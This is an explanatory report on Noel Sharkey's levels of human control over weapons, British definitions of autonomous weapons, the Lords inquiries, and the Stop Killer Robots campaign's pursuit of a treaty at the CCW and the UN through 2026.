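Sharkey ranked weapons by what the person does, whereas engineers commonly rank machines by how autonomous they are. He published a scholarly version of his ranking in 2016 as a book chapter, *Staying in the loop*, and a short guide for CCW delegates in April 2018, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. His verdicts were stricter in the guide.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey in 2014 | Sharkey in 2018 |
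|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Could be acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Could be acceptable with enough time | Unacceptable |
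| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey uses muckrakes as an example of something that an observer in a hurry could mistake for rifles. A drone might, for instance, be watching four men load muckrakes onto a truck at a farm.

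At level 1, a commander studies the farm and has time to ask what else the long objects might be. She weighs whether an attack is necessary and who else it might kill. If a school bus turns into the yard, she sees it and can call off the strike. At level 2, a program offers her the truck, a radio mast and an armoured vehicle. She can still reject the truck if she examines it properly, but she will be inclined to pick it if the program has ranked it first.

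At level 3 she sees only the truck and a button to approve the attack, so now she has to think of a reason to refuse. At level 4 the missile launches in twenty seconds unless she stops it, so the men die if she hesitates or is busy with another screen. At level 5 the program classifies the rakes as rifles and fires, and she finds out afterwards.

Sharkey draws on psychology, particularly Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, to explain why she would probably press the button. People reason both deliberately and automatically. Deliberate reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first and works well for riding a bicycle or playing tennis, but it is a poor way to choose whom to kill. People who rely on it settle on one interpretation without noticing that the scene is ambiguous, and they invent a story to link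 the fragments they can see. They also accept suggestions uncritically and then look for information that confirms them. When the suggestion comes from a computer, psychologists call this automation bias.

Finally, people tend to judge by the evidence in front of them and overlook what might be missing. Sharkey wrote that a man firing a rifle may look hostile until a quick look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

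For evidence he cited an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings, who tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who merely had to approve it became significantly less accurate. His example of level 4 was the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. (He dates this to 2004, but it happened in 2003.)

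The experiment is a good reason to worry about level 3, but it does not show that approval is worthless when the operator has plenty of time, which was the condition Sharkey set in 2014. The Patriot example is more awkward for him, because Patriot defends against aircraft and missiles, and he accepts other defensive systems, such as Phalanx, that leave an operator little time to intervene. He wrote in a footnote to his 2014 summary that these may be acceptable because they repeat a few set actions against military objects, in uncluttered surroundings and under constant human watch. So judging whether a weapon is acceptable requires considering its target and surroundings as well as the level of control.

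In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed combining them through "if-then" rules. The rules specify how much human control the law should require, on a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale, based on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The required level of control could therefore differ between a gun defending a ship at sea and a drone over a village.

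The scale also covers weapons that the campaign's definition leaves out. In a 2024 Lords debate, Lord Clement-Jones raised the use of AI systems to designate targets in Gaza, according to Computer Weekly. If a person approves each target, the weapon is not autonomous under the campaign's definition, but Sharkey's objection to level 3 still fully applies.

### "Higher-level intent and direction"

In Britain the argument stalled at an earlier point, over the meaning of "autonomous". The Ministry of Defence reserved the word for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and called a machine that followed programmed rules and gave predictable results "automated". By this definition the Harpy, which finds and dives on radars by itself, would hardly count as autonomous, so ministers could truthfully say they had no plans for autonomous weapons while buying weapons that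 chose their own targets.

Sharkey objected to the ministry's definition as an expert witness to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, arguing that it set the bar so high that it was effectively meaningless. He told Army Technology in April 2018 that, to roboticists, an autonomous robot is just one that has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program. He said the ministry had used a non-technical sense of the word, related to free will, which gave the impression that autonomous weapons were unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever.

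In its report of 16 April 2018, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the committee largely agreed. Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports that it called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments and gave the ministry eight months to bring it into line. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree the new wording. Sharkey can claim only part of the credit, because he was one of more than 200 witnesses and, according to Army Technology, the expert witnesses generally agreed with him that human oversight was the key factor.

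The ministry answered on 1 May that it had no plans to change the definition, noting that the states at the CCW had not yet agreed on one, according to *Autonomous Weapons* (2018) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The ministry gave the same reason in a later answer. The reason was weak, because the committee had already complained that Britain's definition was itself hindering an international agreement. In July, in *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36 welcomed "some flexibility" in a new ministry paper and thought that pressure from campaigners and parliamentarians, above all the Lords committee, had probably caused it.

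Sharkey told Verdict that summer that the people arguing about definitions at the UN were mainly trying to slow the talks down.

### The 2023 inquiry

Sharkey spoke by video link to a second Lords committee, on AI in weapons systems, on 8 June 2023. He said the campaign's ten years at the UN had been "very depressing". He explained why laboratory tests cannot show how an autonomous weapon will behave in battle. He also described REDOWL, a sniper detector that located a shot by its sound and could immediately turn and fire back. He said that ricochets confused it, that it might also have fired at a friendly soldier who was shooting at the sniper, and that nobody deployed it.

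He was more tentative about weapons already in the field. When he named the Turkish Kargu-2 and two Russian drones, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet, he was mostly repeating what others, including the manufacturers, said about them. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he had not tested such things himself and had "no real evidence" about reported tests of the Kargu-2.

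Sharkey was much firmer about British policy. Ministers had always replied that Britain did not need to support a prohibition because it would not develop autonomous weapons. Sharkey called this "extremely blinkered", because Britain's good behaviour would not stop less responsible countries. He said Britain could lead but tended to follow the United States, and that he often saw the two delegations "huddled in a corner". When the committee asked each witness for one recommendation, Moyes said Britain should support a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly that October. Sharkey agreed, and added that the government should acknowledge the need for a prohibition on "very dangerous autonomous weapons systems". This was narrower than the comprehensive ban proposed in 2013, though the committee had asked for a one-sentence answer.

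The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. It asked the government to:

- adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, a fully autonomous one being a weapon that needs nothing more from an operator, once switched on, to find its targets and attack them with lethal force;
- build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys;
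- show Parliament that it can review such weapons for legality, especially those that go on learning after deployment;
- train operators well enough to override the system.

Airforce Technology reported that the committee also wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The definition of full autonomy is close to the one Sharkey had offered, which he had taken from the Americans. But the peers did not take up his call for a ban. The campaign group Drone Wars described their conclusions as "hardly radical" in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024).

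The government replied in February 2024 in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It agreed that people must remain accountable and that operators need proper training, but it refused to adopt any official definition. In 2018 the ministry had given the lack of an international consensus as its reason. It now said that others would treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some systems, and that this would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Sharkey's suspicion about the arguments over definitions was right, at least about Britain by 2024.

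The government also said it was committed to meaningful human control, the standard that campaigners had promoted for a decade, but it defined the term more loosely. Its definition counts human involvement throughout a weapon's life, including policy, testing, training, setting the weapon's limits and monitoring it in use. Sharkey's conditions apply to each attack. Someone must know the situation in the target area when the attack begins, take an active part in the decision and be able to stop it. A level 5 weapon could never meet those conditions, though it could meet the government's standard if enough qualified people had approved its design and limits beforehand.

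The Lords debated the reply on 19 April 2024. Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, said it had shown that a working definition was possible and complained that Britain had still not endorsed limits on the weapons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

Sharkey was still chairman of ICRAC when he gave evidence in June 2023. ICRAC now lists Asaro as chair and Sharkey as emeritus chair and co-founder, but gives no date for the change. Its three liaisons with the campaign are Asaro, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, and Thompson Chengeta, who has posts at Johannesburg and Oxford.

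## How has the campaign pursued a treaty, and what has it achieved?

The NGOs that launched the campaign in 2013 planned to repeat what many of them had done with landmines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 with six organisations, and five years later 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa. Most armies used mines, but its members treated them as a humanitarian problem and asked for a total ban, which was easy to understand. They won over states one at a time, beginning with small and medium-sized ones, and did not wait for the great powers. They hoped the treaty would stigmatise mines so strongly that even states outside it would use them less, and for about twenty years it largely did.

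Hardly anyone had used autonomous weapons yet, so the campaigners had to change one part of this plan and create the stigma before the weapons spread. The CCW looked like a sensible place to start because the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, the precedent Goose had cited in London, was one of its protocols. The main military powers also belonged to the CCW, and a ban would be worth more if they accepted it.

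The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a handful of military powers had repeatedly used this rule to stop proposals for treaty negotiations. The rule also weakens any text that is adopted, because the chair has to write something that even the most reluctant government will accept.

The landmine campaigners had faced the same obstacle. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to limited restrictions on mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007. Governments negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, the one part of this model they have not yet copied for autonomous weapons.

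Progress inside the CCW has been slow. The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, but at their 2021 review conference they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In November 2023 they gave the experts up to twenty days of meetings over two years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty.

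### From a ban to a two-part treaty

The campaign originally demanded a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", but a government could always say that its own weapons were not fully autonomous, as Britain in effect did. Without the word "fully", however, the ban would cover ship defences such as Phalanx, which even Sharkey accepted.

In November 2019 the campaign published an outline of a different treaty. It would cover every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor data, and place a general duty on states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit weapons that are unacceptable by nature and regulate the rest. The campaign now wants to prohibit systems that target people and systems that nobody can meaningfully control. Users of other systems would have to limit such things as the types of target and the area and duration of an attack. The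 ICRC recommended much the same division in May 2021.

Calling for a treaty that bans some systems and regulates others avoided the argument over "fully" and let states support the treaty without giving up the missile defences they already owned. It also brought the demand closer to the way Moyes sorted weapons for the Lords, by whether the user can control the result. But this demand was harder to explain than a total ban, and the campaign's name still suggested the old one.

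### Counting states

By August 2020, Human Rights Watch had counted 30 states that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's own monitoring project, counted 130 that supported a legally binding instrument. Some of that growth must come from the change in the demand, since a government can want binding rules without wanting a ban. Still, 130 is about two-thirds of the UN's members. The coalition also grew, from 29 organisations in May 2013 to more than 250 in 70 countries by January 2024, according to Human Rights Watch.

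From 2022 the campaign's supporters also worked through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. That year 70 states made a joint statement in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Stop Killer Robots says the first resolution, in 2023, built on that statement. The First Committee votes each autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

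| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia in the committee |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea and Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Russia and the United States, among others |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

The last row comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The page is undated, but no earlier vote produced that total, so it almost certainly refers to the committee's vote in autumn 2026. The headline gives only the votes in favour.

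The small changes in the totals from vote to vote matter little. In 2024 the total rose from 161 to 166 because five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in December, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The important change is that the United States voted against the third resolution after voting for the first two. China, Israel and Turkey were among the states that abstained in the committee in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

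States that vote for these resolutions are not voting for a treaty. In 2024 the Assembly set up informal talks in New York for the following year, open to NGOs as well as governments, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In 2025 the First Committee called on the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Russia, which has a veto in the CCW, opposed even this. It had objected in 2023 that the first resolution sought to undermine the CCW's work, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

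### The expert text of September 2026

Since 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group had been revising a "rolling text" of elements for an instrument. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that agreed. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, enough to open negotiations on their own if the CCW had used majority voting. In a joint appeal on 25 August, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called the group's work an "ideal basis" for negotiations.

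The group's last session ran over into Saturday 5 September, when all 128 parties agreed on a text. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch government welcomed the text as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), while campaign groups accused leading countries of stalling.

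The Dutch had some reason to be pleased, since delegates had argued about definitions for a dozen years and Britain had refused to adopt one as recently as 2024. But the 76 states had endorsed versions of the text from before the final week of bargaining, not necessarily the version that resulted. The reluctant states also gave up little by agreeing, because nobody had decided whether the instrument would be binding.

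### The review conference

The experts' mandate expired in 2026, so the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding treaty, to be completed within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. Guterres had called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, and he and Pope Leo XIV backed the push for binding rules.

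Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). It kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations continued informally to get around the veto. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Citing Politico, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a partly binding "hybrid document", and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

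By the middle of the week, the campaign had counted 98 states as supporters. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, makes a slightly stronger claim than Jurist, which describes the states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Reuters put the figure at around 100. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of the keenest governments softened their positions in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

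Negotiators announced a deal at half past four on Saturday morning. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide the main question, whether the instrument should be binding, only after that. The deal goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which let the experts draft only elements of an instrument.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the meeting, called it a "significant step forward". The campaign called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to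 a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. A diplomat quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* probably gave the most accurate assessment, saying that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

Russia resisted a treaty, arguing that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Most other governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, according to Jurist. The Associated Press wrote that Russia and the United States resisted because they want more freedom to develop the weapons.

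The Russian argument has some merit, because a commander who sends out any weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers already breaks the law. But existing law does not specify how much a commander must know about each attack, or how long a machine may keep choosing targets after someone releases it. The campaign's treaty would fill those gaps.

### A function, not a type of weapon

Some of the campaign's difficulties may come from the model it copied. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, made this criticism in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, published online in 2020. Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so the criticism came from inside the movement. They argued that earlier campaigns had succeeded against particular types of weapon, such as landmines, which a soldier can recognise, count and destroy. Autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon.

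A software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks, so an inspector cannot count the autonomous weapons in a warehouse. Armies could also give up mines without changing much else about how they fought, whereas they expect autonomy to be useful in the air, at sea and on land.

Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign relied too heavily on harm to civilians. That argument had worked against landmines, which had thousands of victims, but it might no longer apply to autonomous weapons if the technology improved. Article 36 had given a similar warning in 2012. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to put human dignity first, and to demand human control instead of trying to outlaw a category of weapon.

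The campaign had started to move this way before the article came out. The 2019 treaty outline centres on human control and defines the weapons it covers by what they do. The campaign has since adopted the phrase "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data that a machine acts on, which is a version of the dignity argument. A ban on targeting people also fits that argument better than the one about civilians, because it would protect soldiers too.

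This answers the complaint about the message more fully than the complaint about verification. A rule that a person must understand and limit each attack is still hard for an outsider to check, because the evidence is in the software and in what the operator knew. The campaign also could not reasonably drop its argument about civilian harm, because many governments are moved more by the prospect of civilian deaths than by appeals to dignity.

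### Weapons already in use

The campaign set out to stop autonomous weapons before anyone used them, and it is too late for that. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, refers to a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. But many of the drones in those wars have human pilots, so how far autonomous weapons have spread is less clear than some of the coverage suggests.

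Imogen Foulkes (2026) writes in NPR's *Killer robots* that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, but that people remain in control for now, if very remotely. She also cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. That figure covers drones in general, so it gives little indication of who or what chose the targets. According to the Associated Press, activists themselves say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances and are not in widespread use.

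This and the Ukrainian test that New Scientist reported suggest that fully autonomous attacks on people have begun but are still rare. Governments are preparing for more. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, Stanciuc reports. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on AI risks, told NPR that criminal groups and individuals can easily buy or build some of these weapons, unlike nuclear ones. If she is right, the stigma will have to deter many people who take no part in the Geneva talks.

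### Leaving the CCW

After the review conference, the Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). *An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, had already described how states could negotiate by themselves, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions, or through the General Assembly, where no government has a veto. The Assembly approved the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it, and launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

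The objection is that the states developing the weapons would probably not join a treaty. That was also true of mines, but the stigma on mines worked partly because people could see who had laid them and whom they had maimed. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon can say that an operator approved the strike, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise. The stigma on mines has also weakened among some of Russia's neighbours, with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrawing from the Ottawa treaty since 2025.

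Even so, the case for leaving the CCW is now stronger. Its only new rules on a type of weapon in thirty years are in a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions, and the new mandate lets Russia and the United States veto the result in 2028, as they could in 2026. A separate treaty would at least bind its members, which could include many of the countries that buy such weapons or make parts for them. It would also define what counts as unacceptable, so governments outside it could be accused of breaking a specific standard.

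Whether Moyes's forecast proves right will probably also depend on the choice of forum. He told the Lords in June 2023 that he expected a treaty within three to five years, and Sharkey agreed. Three years have passed, and the five-year deadline is June 2028. The experts do not have to report until some time in 2028, and they may recommend a non-binding measure. The Canadian process on landmines took fourteen months from invitation to signature, and the Norwegian process on cluster munitions took fifteen months to reach an agreed text. States that started early in 2027 and worked at that speed could still meet the forecast, but only outside the CCW.
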